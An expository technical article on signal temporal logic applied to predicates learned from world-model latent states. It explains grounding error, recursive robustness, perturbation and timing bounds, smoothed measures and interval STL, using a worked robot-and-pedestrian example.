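# Signal temporal logic with safety margins when predicates are learned

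## Temporal specifications, learned predicates and grounding error

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on real-valued quantities over time, such as "the clearance between the robot and the nearest person always stays above 1 m". Engineers use it to check simulated or recorded behaviour, to monitor machines while they run, and to plan motions that meet a requirement. Much of the early work concerned analog circuits, where a simulation provides every voltage directly. A robot with a camera instead needs a neural network to estimate the clearance from images, or from the internal state of a model that predicts what will happen next, and the estimate can be wrong. Engineers can then check the requirement only against these estimates, and whether the result also holds in the world depends on how large the errors are.

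### Stating requirements over time

Temporal logics describe sequences of states. The basic unit of linear temporal logic (LTL) is an atomic proposition, a statement such as "the robot is in the lab" that is either true or false in each state. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that signal temporal logic (STL), unlike LTL, applies to continuous signals and has operators with explicit time limits. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* by adding numerical conditions to an existing logic of timed events.

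Each atomic statement in STL is defined by a predicate function h that maps the state x to a real number. The statement is true exactly when h(x) ≥ 0. For example, the condition "gap ≥ 6" from *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) becomes h(x) = gap − 6. Upper limits reverse the signs, so "within 0.5 m of the goal" becomes h(x) = 0.5 − distance. The cut-offs, 6 and 0.5 in these examples, are called thresholds.

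Larger formulas combine atomic statements using logical connectives and three temporal operators, each of which applies over a time window from a to b. Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Formula | True at time t when |
|---|---|
| not φ | φ is false at t |
| φ and ψ | φ and ψ are both true at t |
| φ or ψ | at least one of them is true at t |
| always φ | φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b |
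| eventually φ | φ is true at one or more times from t + a to t + b |
| φ until ψ | ψ is true at some time from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t up to that time |

"Until" is the basic operator, and the other two are defined from it. "Eventually φ" means that something trivially true holds until φ does, and "always φ" means that "not φ" never happens.

Most of the expressive power comes from nesting operators. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal x that must settle after a trigger. |x| must always stay below 6, and whenever the trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second requirement nests an "always" over 300 units inside an "eventually" over 600 units, which is itself inside an "always" over the whole run.

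The windows also determine how much of the signal is needed before the formula has a definite truth value. The settling condition needs 900 time units after the trigger, the sum of its two windows. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses only formulas whose windows are all finite, because a finite stretch of signal is then always enough. It also treats time as discrete steps, which is how cameras and planners deliver their data. A check made during operation usually has only part of the signal it needs. One remedy is to predict the rest. Another is to use operators that look backwards ("always over the last ten steps"), as *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) does. A backward-looking monitor needs no forecast, but it gives no warning of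 what a plan is about to do.

### World models and latent states

A world model is a learned model that encodes observations into an internal state and predicts how that state changes under actions. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, find no consensus on what a world model is or should predict, and some researchers apply the term to video generators. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, uses the narrower sense that matters for safety checks, in which the model must predict the next state from the current state or observation and an action, and producing plausible video is not enough. The internal state, called the latent state, is a vector that stores what the model has inferred about the situation. It has to hold more than the latest image, since a pedestrian who has stepped behind a van is still there.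 Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, accordingly describes it as the model's account of the environment and not merely a compressed observation.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model with two parts. An encoder combines the new observation with the model's previous prediction to produce the current latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Feeding each prediction back into the transition model with another action produces an imagined trajectory, a series of predicted latent states. A planner can generate many of these trajectories, compare them and discard the dangerous ones before the robot moves.

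STL would be used to discard the dangerous imagined trajectories, but its formula refers to distances in metres, and an imagined trajectory is a series of vectors (544 numbers each in one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations) in which no particular entry is the distance to the pedestrian. Nobody can measure that distance either, because the moment is in the future. The remaining option is to train another function, called a learned predicate, that takes a latent state and returns a value for h. It may be a small network that outputs a position, a classifier for safe and unsafe states, or a distance to the encoding of a reference image. Learned predicates are also needed without any prediction when the only sensor is a camera. Hoxha and colleagues' monitor, for example, must infer distances, velocities and clearances from pixels.

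The latent state is not guaranteed to retain the quantity in question. Kim points out that a latent state can be good enough to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing an action. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect safety analysis of imagined trajectories would assure only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". How far that representation differs from the world is a separate empirical question.

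### Grounding error as a number

Write ĥ(z) for the value that a learned predicate computes from the latent state z, and h(x) for the true value in the corresponding state of the world. The grounding error is the difference

e = ĥ(z) − h(x).

Grounding error has the same unit as the quantity being estimated. If the learned predicate puts a pedestrian 2.5 m away and the true distance is 2.3 m, the grounding error is 0.2 m. For a clearance, a positive error makes the situation look safer than it is, and a negative error makes it look more dangerous. On an imagined trajectory, the world model may predict the wrong future, and the learned predicate may also estimate the quantity incorrectly from the latent state it receives.

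Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured the two together. They state their rules in a logic designed for legal reasoning, not in STL, but they face the same problem of getting facts out of a world model. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide, and a rule forbids the centre cell. The planner receives a camera image and the arm's joint readings, and a learned probe recovers the cube's position from the latent state. Over all executed actions, the median error was 1.9 cm and the mean was 3.1 cm. The error reached 6.7 cm, half a cell, at the 90th percentile and 19 cm, more than a whole cell, at the 99th.

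Errors of that size changed behaviour. The agent that pruned every action predicted to violate the rules complied with them in 64.7% of episodes. The same planner with the same rules complied in 93% when it used the simulator's true positions instead of predicted ones, so most of the failures came from grounding error. Grounding error also triggered a rule when it did not apply. The rule that orders the cube out of the forbidden cell took effect 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in that cell.

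An older way of describing faulty perception is to count wrong labels rather than measure numerical error. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, consider a car whose perception module classifies what stands on the pavement as a pedestrian, another object or nothing. Guarantees for the controller usually assume that this label is correct. The paper instead starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier reports each class for each true class, and uses it to compute the probability that the car satisfies its LTL specification. This approach is sensible when the property being perceived is a category. According to *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), the vast majority of work that trains agents on structured or temporal-logic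 tasks does not account for labelling errors.

An "always" formula is true only if its condition holds at every step. This is one drawback of using labels for a requirement such as a minimum clearance, because a single wrong label can change the result. If a classifier mislabels each step independently with 1% probability, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 safe steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real errors tend to cluster, which changes this figure but does not remove the problem. Conversely, a single missed violation can make a dangerous run look safe.

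The second drawback is that a label does not record how close the predicate was to changing value. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the condition is that a gripper is not holding an object. The monitor measures the distance between the encoding of the current camera image and encodings of reference images in which the object is free, and the condition counts as true up to a distance of 0.409. Over four steps the distances were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the labels are true, true, true and false. "Always" correctly fails on the last step, because the gripper had grasped the object by then. But the third step passed by only 0.006, so a slightly larger error could have reversed its label, while the first step passed by 0.082. A bound on the grounding error can show which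 labels are unreliable only if the distances have been kept.

### A robot, a pedestrian and a goal

A small example makes the problem concrete. A robot must always keep at least 1.0 m from a pedestrian and must eventually come within 0.5 m of its goal. With c for the clearance and d for the distance to the goal, both in metres, the formula is

always (c − 1.0 ≥ 0) and eventually (0.5 − d ≥ 0),

where both time windows run from step 0 to step 5. A planner proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts the resulting latent states, and learned predicates turn each latent state into two distances.

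| Step | Predicted clearance (m) | At least 1.0 m? | Predicted goal distance (m) | Within 0.5 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | yes | 3.0 | no |
| 1 | 1.7 | yes | 2.3 | no |
| 2 | 1.4 | yes | 1.6 | no |
| 3 | 1.3 | yes | 1.0 | no |
| 4 | 1.6 | yes | 0.6 | no |
| 5 | 2.0 | yes | 0.35 | yes |

Both parts of the formula are true on the predicted values, and so is the whole formula. But the robot's safety depends on the real pedestrian, who may not behave as predicted. How wrong could these twelve numbers be before the formula becomes false?

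### Threshold and safety margin

That question depends on the 1.0 m threshold, which someone had to choose. The threshold defines "too close". The safety margin is a separate choice. It is the amount by which the result computed from the robot's predictions must clear the threshold before anyone accepts the formula as satisfied.

Waldner and colleagues' experiment contains both, and the effects are large enough to compare. Their rule puts the centre cell off limits, but this could apply to the cube's centre or to its whole footprint, and along the entire path or only where the cube comes to rest. The researchers rescored the same 400 episodes of the rule-abiding agent under these readings. The agent obeyed the rule in 97.8% of episodes if only the centre's resting position counts, and in 65.5% if the whole footprint counts along the entire path. Better perception would not settle which reading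 is right, because they are different interpretations of the rule.

They then kept the rule unchanged and added a 4 cm cushion to the footprint that the planner had to keep out of the forbidden cell, to allow for prediction error. The share of episodes in which the agent kept to the rules rose from 64.7% to 88.7%. This time the agent behaved differently and was judged by the same standard. The cushion is a safety margin in the sense used here.

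A planner that requires a predicted clearance of 1.2 m computes the same thing whether its designers believe that pedestrians should be given 1.2 m, or believe that 1.0 m is enough and add 0.2 m for error in their distance estimates. But with a more accurate camera, only designers with the second view could reduce the figure. And if recordings show that the robot passed at a true distance of 1.1 m, it violated a 1.2 m requirement but met a 1.0 m one.

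## How the robustness degree is computed and what it guarantees

In the robot example, all twelve predicted distances can be wrong by up to 0.15 m in either direction without making the formula false. This margin is the robustness degree of the predicted trajectory, written ρ. It is calculated from the predicted values using a few rules, and a short proof shows why errors smaller than ρ cannot change whether the formula is true.

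### The recursive rules

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) starts from ordinary true-or-false logic and writes +1 for true and −1 for false. "And" returns the smaller of two numbers, "or" returns the larger, and "not" changes the sign. "Always" is an "and" over every time in its window, so it returns the smallest value, while "eventually" returns the largest. These rules also work for other numbers, so the paper changes only the atomic statements, which contribute the value of h instead of its sign.

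| Formula | Robustness degree at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until ψ | for each t′ from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest value of φ from t to t′; then take the largest result |

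In the rule for "until", t′ is a candidate time for ψ to hold. For each t′, the rule takes the smaller of ψ's robustness at t′ and φ's lowest robustness before t′. The robustness of "until" is the largest of these values over all candidate times. Definitions differ on whether φ must also hold at t′.

For the robot, the two predicate functions are c − 1.0 for the clearance and 0.5 − d for the goal. Their values in metres are:

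| Step | c − 1.0 | 0.5 − d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

The clearance must always be sufficient, so that part of the formula takes the smallest value in its column, 0.3. The robot has to reach the goal only once, so the goal part takes the largest value in its column, 0.15. "And" returns the smaller of the two, so the whole formula has ρ = 0.15. Suppose instead that the robot had to keep its distance only until it reached the goal. Counting step 5 as the arrival gives 0.15, the smaller of 0.15 and 0.3. Any earlier step gives a negative number because the robot has not arrived yet. The result is the largest of these values, which is again 0.15.

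In a nested formula, the inner part has a value at every step, and the outer operator is applied to those values. Suppose the robot must at some point stay within 1.2 m of the goal for two consecutive steps. If d is the distance to the goal, the values of 1.2 − d are −1.8, −1.1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.85. The inner "always" takes the smaller of each neighbouring pair, which gives −1.8, −1.1, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The outer "eventually" takes the largest of these, 0.6.

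A trajectory satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the trajectory may do either. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) gives the example of the statement x ≥ 5 when x is exactly 5. The statement is true and its negation is false, but both have ρ = 0.

The rules only select a value or change its sign, so a single entry in the table determines the result. If the pedestrian had been 5 m away at step 0 instead of 2.1 m, ρ would still be 0.15. This discards information that a planner may want. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a car to overtake a broken-down vehicle. The car returns to its lane in only one of them, but the requirement to stay in the lane has the same ρ for both because they cross the lane boundary by the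 same maximum distance.

### The distance to the nearest violation

The idea that ρ measures tolerance to error comes from Fainekos and Pappas (2009), *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. They work with metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL in which each atomic statement stands for a set of values. Their opening example requires that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. They plot two oscillating signals that both pass a true-or-false check of this requirement, one comfortably and the other barely. A little added noise makes the second signal violate it.

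The rules in the table do distinguish such cases. Suppose a signal falls to −12 and then peaks at 10.3 within the allowed time. The requirement at the moment of the dip is "the signal is not below −10, or it eventually exceeds 10". "Not below −10" has the value −2 and "eventually exceeds 10" has the value 0.3, so the "or" returns 0.3. With a peak of 14 it would return 4.

Fainekos and Pappas treat an entire signal as one point in a space of signals. The distance between two signals is the largest difference between them at any time:

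distance(s, s′) = the largest value of |s(t) − s′(t)| over all t.

For signals with several components, any suitable distance between two states replaces the absolute value. This metric does not depend on how often two signals differ. A clearance record that is 0.2 m too high at one step is as far from the true record as one that is 0.2 m too high at all six.

A formula divides this space into the signals that satisfy it and the signals that violate it. Fainekos and Pappas define the robustness degree of a satisfying signal as its distance from the set of violating signals. For a violating signal, it is minus the distance from the satisfying set. Any signal closer to the original signal than this distance gets the same verdict, and these nearby signals fill a tube around the original. For the robot's clearance, the tube extends 0.3 m above and below the predicted values, and its lower edge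 touches the 1.0 m threshold at step 3.

This definition guarantees what a safety check needs, but the distance is hard to compute. For a finite record, Fainekos and Pappas describe a procedure that goes through every combination of truth values and keeps those that satisfy the formula. Two atomic statements have 4^6 = 4,096 combinations over six steps and about 10^60 over 100 steps. The recursive rules avoid this enumeration. The running time of Donzé and Maler's algorithm is proportional to the size of the formula, and an "and" takes time proportional to the number of samples.

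Fainekos and Pappas prove that the recursive value is never larger in magnitude than the exact distance. If a signal satisfies the formula, the recursive value lies between zero and the distance to the nearest signal that violates it. If the signal violates the formula, the value lies between zero and the negative of the distance to the nearest signal that satisfies it. They therefore call the recursive value the robustness estimate and reserve "robustness degree" for the exact distance. Later papers often use "robustness degree" for the recursive value, as *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) does, and ρ denotes the recursive value here.

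A small formula from Fainekos and Pappas shows how the estimate can fall short. Take a signal that stays at x = 0 and the requirement

always (x is between −1 and 2, or x is between −2 and 1).

At x = 0, the nearest end of the first range is −1 and the nearest end of the second is 1, so both statements have the value 1, and so does the recursive result. But the two ranges together cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal has to move by 2 before it violates the requirement. The results differ because the rule for "or" considers each range separately, whereas the signal has to be outside both at once to violate the requirement. A more extreme case is the requirement "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0". No signal can violate it, so the distance to a violation is infinite, but the recursive value at x = 0 is zero.

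For a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always", with any "not" applied directly to an atomic statement, Fainekos and Pappas prove that the two numbers are equal. The robot's formula also contains an "eventually", so this result does not cover it, but we can check it directly. Breaking the clearance part takes an error of more than 0.3 m at step 3. Breaking the goal part takes an error of more than 0.15 m at step 5, since the robot is outside the goal region at every other step. The smallest damaging error is therefore 0.15 m, the same as ρ.

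### Why errors do not accumulate

Donzé and Maler state the guarantee in a form that suits learned predicates. It concerns errors in the values of the predicate functions, whatever caused them. If ρ = r and r is positive, the verdict stays the same as long as every predicate value changes by less than r. A learned predicate produces such a value directly, so nobody has to know how large the error in the underlying state was. (A bound on errors in position or another part of the state first needs a conversion factor, called a Lipschitz constant.)

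A slightly stronger result bounds the difference between ρ̂, the robustness degree computed from the learned values ĥ, and ρ, the robustness degree computed from the true values h.

If the learned function ĥ is within ε of the true function h for every predicate in the formula, at every time the formula refers to, then the robustness degree ρ̂ computed from the learned predicates is within ε of the true robustness degree ρ.

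The proof starts with the atomic statements and works outwards through the formula.

For an atomic statement, ρ is simply h, so the claim is the assumption itself.

"Not" changes the sign of both the learned and the true value. The difference between them keeps its size.

"And" and "always" take a minimum. Let a₁, …, aₘ be the learned values of the parts and b₁, …, bₘ the true ones, with each aᵢ within ε of bᵢ. Let bⱼ be the smallest true value. Then

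min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≤ aⱼ ≤ bⱼ + ε = min(b₁, …, bₘ) + ε.

Swapping the a's and b's gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two minima differ by at most ε, even if they occur at different steps.

"Or" and "eventually" take a maximum. Changing all the signs turns a maximum into a minimum, so the same argument applies.

"Until" takes minima first and then a maximum over the results. None of these steps enlarges the error.

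Every formula consists of finitely many such operations, so the same bound holds for the whole formula. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of this kind for formulas without "until", and *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives one that also covers "until".

The result is useful because errors in a long formula do not accumulate. If each of the robot's twelve distances is wrong by up to 0.1 m, their sum may be wrong by 1.2 m, but ρ is wrong by at most 0.1 m. A formula with a thousand steps and five nested operators has the same bound, provided that ε bounds the error in every predicate value the formula uses.

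No one can tighten the bound without knowing more about the errors. *Unfolding Continuous Time* defines versions of a formula that loosen or tighten the condition by ε, which raises or lowers the recursive value by exactly ε. Errors of size ε have the same effect if they all raise the predicates' margins or all lower them. Suppose every predicted clearance is 0.14 m too high and every predicted goal distance is 0.14 m too low. The true values are then 0.16 for the clearance part and 0.01 for the goal part, so the formula still holds with ρ = 0.01. With errors of 0.16 m, the goal part falls to −0.01 and the formula is false.

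A false acceptance can happen only when ρ̂ overestimates ρ. If the learned values never exceed the true ones by more than ε, the inequality above shows that ρ̂ never exceeds ρ by more than ε, no matter how far the learned values fall below the true ones at other times. This bound holds once any "not" has been moved inwards to the atomic statements, because a sign change turns an underestimate into an overestimate. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) proves a one-sided bound under the same restriction. For the robot, the one-sided bound requires a limit on how much the model overestimates clearances and underestimates distances to the goal.

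The perturbation bound covers small mistakes in the formula's thresholds, since requiring 1.0 m where 1.1 m was correct has the same effect as a constant error of 0.1 m in the clearance. It does not cover other mistakes in the formula, such as omitting the cyclist or using "eventually" where the designer meant "always".

The formula must also be checked against values from the right times. The windows of nested operators add up, as in the settling example, and by Renganathan's general rule, "and" and "or" look as far ahead as whichever of their parts looks furthest. The robot's formula looks five steps ahead, so checking it takes six values of each predicate. If the values arrive late, or if the window should have ended at step 4, the theorem is applied to the wrong numbers. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens between samples.

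Finally, the bound ε has to hold at all of these times. One exception breaks the guarantee, just as one wrong label can change the result of an "always" formula. If the bound held with 99% probability for each value separately and the errors were independent, it would hold for all twelve values only about 89% of the time.

### When the values are right but late

Donzé and Maler point out that ρ does not fully capture errors in timing. They compare three signals that must become positive at least once during a time window. One is positive for much of the window, one has only a short spike, and one rises just before the deadline. All three reach the same maximum, so they have the same ρ. But shifting the last signal slightly later makes it miss the window and violate the formula.

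The robot has this problem too, because it enters the goal region at the last permitted step. If it moves exactly as predicted but one step late, its distance to the goal at step 5 is 0.6 m instead of 0.35 m, and it fails. The perturbation bound still holds, because the delay appears as errors in the signal's value. These errors are 0.7 m at steps 1 and 2 and 0.25 m at step 5, so ε would have to be at least 0.7 m, much more than the 0.15 m margin.

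Sudden changes make this much worse. Suppose a person steps out of a doorway, and the clearance to the nearest person drops from 6.0 m to 1.4 m between two steps. A world model predicts the event correctly but places it one step late. Its error is 4.6 m at that step and zero everywhere else, so the largest-deviation metric is 4.6 m. No plan that passes near people could meet a safety margin of that size. The bound holds but is too loose to be useful here, because the smallest clearance is 1.4 m in both the prediction and reality, and the delay does not affect an "always" requirement that covers the whole period.

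Donzé and Maler therefore define a second kind of robustness, measured in time. For an atomic statement, the left time robustness is how long the statement has already had its current truth value, and the right time robustness is how long it will keep that value. Both are positive if the statement is true and negative if it is false. The usual minimum and maximum rules extend them to complete formulas. If the left time robustness is s, delaying every change of truth value by less than s leaves the verdict unchanged. The right time robustness gives the same guarantee for changes that come early.

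When the robot reaches its goal at step 5, the statement "within 0.5 m" has just become true, so its left time robustness is zero. "Eventually" also returns zero, so the plan has no guaranteed tolerance for delay. A plan that reached the goal at step 3 and stayed there would have a value of 2, regardless of its spatial margin.

These definitions handle delays and early arrivals separately, but a world model may well predict the pedestrian too late and the robot too early in the same trajectory. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) defines a measure that allows each atomic statement to shift in either direction. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes shifting all components of a signal by the same amount from shifting each by a different amount. The tolerance for a common shift is easier to compute, but it is only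 an upper limit on the tolerance for separate shifts, so a designer who computes it alone could overestimate how much mistiming a plan can tolerate.

Robustness in space also trades off against robustness in time. Donzé and Maler's combined measure gives how long a predicate value stays above a chosen level c. Looking back from step 5, the robot's clearance has exceeded the requirement by at least 0.6 m for one step and by at least 0.3 m for all five. Someone who expects small errors in distance can thus tolerate larger errors in timing. Halder and colleagues found only a few planners that optimise time robustness and none that optimise the standard combined measure.

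### Smoothed and averaged versions

Many planners search for a trajectory with a high ρ by making repeated small improvements, so they need to know how ρ changes when each value changes a little. The exact minimum makes this search difficult because it depends on only one value at a time, and its slope changes abruptly when a different value becomes the smallest. Exact solvers exist for simple models, but Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) explain in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* that these solvers add an integer variable for every predicate at every time step, and their running time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. A common alternative replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth functions.

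The standard choice is the log-sum-exp function. For m values it gives

smooth min = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₘ)),
smooth max = (1/β) ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ)).

A larger β brings the smooth minimum and maximum closer to the exact operators. Gilpin and colleagues prove that the smooth minimum of m values is never above the true minimum and at most ln(m)/β below it. The gap reaches this bound when all the values are equal. For six steps and β = 10, the bound is ln(6)/10, or about 0.18 m, which is more than half of the robot's 0.3 m clearance margin.

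The actual shift is often smaller. For the robot's six clearance values, the smooth minimum is 0.264, only 0.036 below the true minimum. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) gives a tighter limit that depends on the gap between the two smallest values. Here that gap is 0.1 and the limit is 0.104. Raising β to 100 reduces the general limit to 0.018. According to *STLCG++* (2025), it is common in deep learning to increase β gradually, so that the approximation is closer by the end of the search. *GradSTL* (2025) describes a version whose smoothing parameter can be set to zero, which restores the exact minimum and maximum.

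An underestimate of this kind can make a planner reject some good plans, but not accept any bad ones. The smooth maximum is an overestimate, so it can make the planner accept bad plans. For example, if a robot waits 0.55 m from its goal for all six steps, it never comes within 0.5 m, and the true value of the goal part is −0.05. With β = 10, the smooth maximum is −0.05 + 0.18 = 0.13. A planner that relies on the sign would accept this trajectory even if every prediction is perfect, although the robot never reaches the goal.

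There are two simple ways to correct the overestimate. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) subtracts its largest possible value, which is ln(2)/β for two terms. With six terms, subtracting ln(6)/β returns the waiting robot's value to −0.05. Gilpin and colleagues instead replace the maximum with a weighted average in which larger values receive exponentially larger weights. An average cannot exceed the largest value. If every "not" applies directly to an atomic statement, their smoothed result never exceeds ρ. With β = 10, it is 0.107 for the robot's complete formula, compared with the exact 0.15.

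The perturbation bound still holds under log-sum-exp smoothing, so input errors of at most ε change the smoothed value by at most ε. The argument is the same as for the exact minimum, which needs only two properties: raising any input never lowers the result, and raising all inputs by ε raises the result by exactly ε. The smoothed value still differs from ρ, so a planner that uses the uncorrected smooth maximum must add that difference to its safety margin, once for each nested maximum.

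Gilpin and colleagues' weighted average lacks the first property, because it can change by more than the values it averages. With β = 10, the average of 0.2 and 0 is 0.176. If the values change by 0.05 each, to 0.25 and −0.05, the average rises by 0.060. A margin of ε is still safe for accepting a plan. The smoothed value never exceeds ρ̂, and ρ̂ never exceeds ρ by more than ε, so if the smoothed value is above ε, the true ρ must be positive.

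Welikala and colleagues add a measure with the opposite property, that a negative value proves a violation. This is more useful to engineers searching for failures who want every reported failure to be real, but it is the wrong choice for approving a plan.

Averaged measures use every step, and some researchers prefer them because they reflect how long a violation lasts. If each value is off by at most ε, a plain average is also off by at most ε. But its sign is not a reliable test of whether the formula is satisfied. The six clearance values average 0.68 m, although an error of just over 0.3 m at step 3 would mean a violation. If every clearance were 0.5 m lower than predicted, the robot would come too close at steps 2 and 3, but the average would still be 0.18 m.

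More careful averaged measures restore the guarantee about the sign. All eleven measures that Halder and colleagues compare are sound, which means that a positive value implies that the trajectory satisfies the formula. The size of the value can still mislead. In their example, a conjunction joins two requirements with values −100 and 0.1. A measure based on power means returns about −50, while the recursive rule returns −100. This difference matters for a safety margin, which compares the computed value with ε and so depends on its size as well as its sign.

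| Version | Largest change when predicate errors are at most ε | Does a positive value prove satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum and maximum | ε | yes |
| Log-sum-exp for both | ε | no, the maximum can be too high |
| Log-sum-exp with corrected maximum | ε | yes |
| Gilpin and colleagues' version | can exceed ε | yes |
| Plain average instead of the minimum | ε | no |

The last column assumes that the predicate values are correct and that any "not" applies directly to an atomic statement. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the exact minimum and maximum remain the most common choice in testing and monitoring. A planner can also use a smooth version to search for a trajectory, then compute that trajectory's exact ρ̂, which takes little time, and compare it with ε.

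## Turning an error bound into a verdict

Errors of at most ε in the predicate values change the robustness degree by at most ε, so the true ρ lies between ρ̂ − ε and ρ̂ + ε. The formula is satisfied if this range is entirely above zero, violated if it is entirely below zero, and undecided if the range contains zero.

| Computed value | True ρ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ρ̂ ≥ ε | zero or more | satisfied |
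| ρ̂ < −ε | below zero | violated |
| anything in between | could have either sign | undecided |

The first row counts ρ = 0 as satisfied. A designer who wants to exclude that borderline case can require ρ̂ > ε.

The robot's predicted trajectory has ρ̂ = 0.15. If no distance is wrong by more than 0.1 m, the true value lies between 0.05 and 0.25 and the trajectory satisfies the formula. If the distances may be wrong by up to 0.2 m, the true value lies between −0.05 and 0.35. The verdict is then undecided, because the predictions are too inaccurate to show whether the robot will meet the requirement.

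A planner that needs only a yes or no can treat "undecided" as "violated" and accept a plan only if ρ̂ is at least ε, which makes ε the safety margin. The "undecided" verdict is more useful to an engineer searching a recorded run for faults, because it separates definite violations from stretches where the camera was too poor to show whether a violation occurred.

This rule uses a single error bound, ε, for the whole formula, so ε must cover the largest error of any predicate at any time. Suppose the robot knows the position of its goal, a fixed marker, to within 0.05 m, but its clearance from a moving pedestrian only to within 0.2 m. The rule then needs ε = 0.2 and rejects the plan, but only because the value of the goal part, which the robot knows to within 0.05 m, is below 0.2. The rule is even more awkward to apply to a formula that limits both clearance and speed, because ε must cover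 errors in both metres and metres per second.

### An interval for every predicate

*Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) keeps each predicate's error separate. Each predicate has a lower and an upper value, and the operators propagate both through the formula. In the first row of this table, ε is the error bound for that predicate at that time.

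| Formula | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | ĥ − ε | ĥ + ε |
| not φ | minus the upper value of φ | minus the lower value of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two lower values | the smaller of the two upper values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two lower values | the larger of the two upper values |
| always φ | the smallest lower value in the window | the smallest upper value in the window |
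| eventually φ | the largest lower value in the window | the largest upper value in the window |

The interval for "until" comes from applying the usual rule once to the lower values and once to the upper ones. The formula is satisfied if its final lower value is at least zero, violated if its final upper value is below zero, and otherwise undecided. Baird and colleagues prove that the true ρ always lies in the final interval if every true predicate value lies in its own interval. The proof relies on the fact that increasing an input of a minimum or maximum function never lowers the result, so setting all the inputs to their lowest values gives the lowest possible result.

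With an error of 0.2 m on both predicates, the robot's intervals are:

| Step | c − 1.0 | 0.5 − d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.9, 1.3] | [−2.7, −2.3] |
| 1 | [0.5, 0.9] | [−2.0, −1.6] |
| 2 | [0.2, 0.6] | [−1.3, −0.9] |
| 3 | [0.1, 0.5] | [−0.7, −0.3] |
| 4 | [0.4, 0.8] | [−0.3, 0.1] |
| 5 | [0.8, 1.2] | [−0.05, 0.35] |

"Always" takes the smallest lower value and the smallest upper value in the clearance column, which gives [0.1, 0.5]. "Eventually" takes the largest of each in the goal column, which gives [−0.05, 0.35]. "And" takes the smaller of each from these two intervals, which gives [−0.05, 0.35]. This interval contains zero, so the formula is undecided. The range is the same as 0.15 ± 0.2 because the two methods give the same range when the error is equal everywhere. The separate intervals also show that the robot certainly keeps its distance and that only its arrival is in doubt.

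If the error on the goal distance falls to 0.05 m, the goal part becomes [0.10, 0.20], while the clearance part remains [0.1, 0.5]. The conjunction is [0.10, 0.20], so the formula is satisfied, although a single margin of 0.2 would reject the plan. The single margin subtracts the pedestrian's error from the goal's value, whereas interval STL subtracts only each value's own error.

The error bound can also change over time, which is useful because a world model's predictions usually get worse further ahead. Suppose the bound on the clearance error grows by 0.04 m per step and reaches 0.2 m at step 5. The closest approach comes at step 3, when the bound is 0.12 m, so the clearance part has a lower bound of 0.18 instead of the 0.1 that a constant 0.2 m error bound would give.

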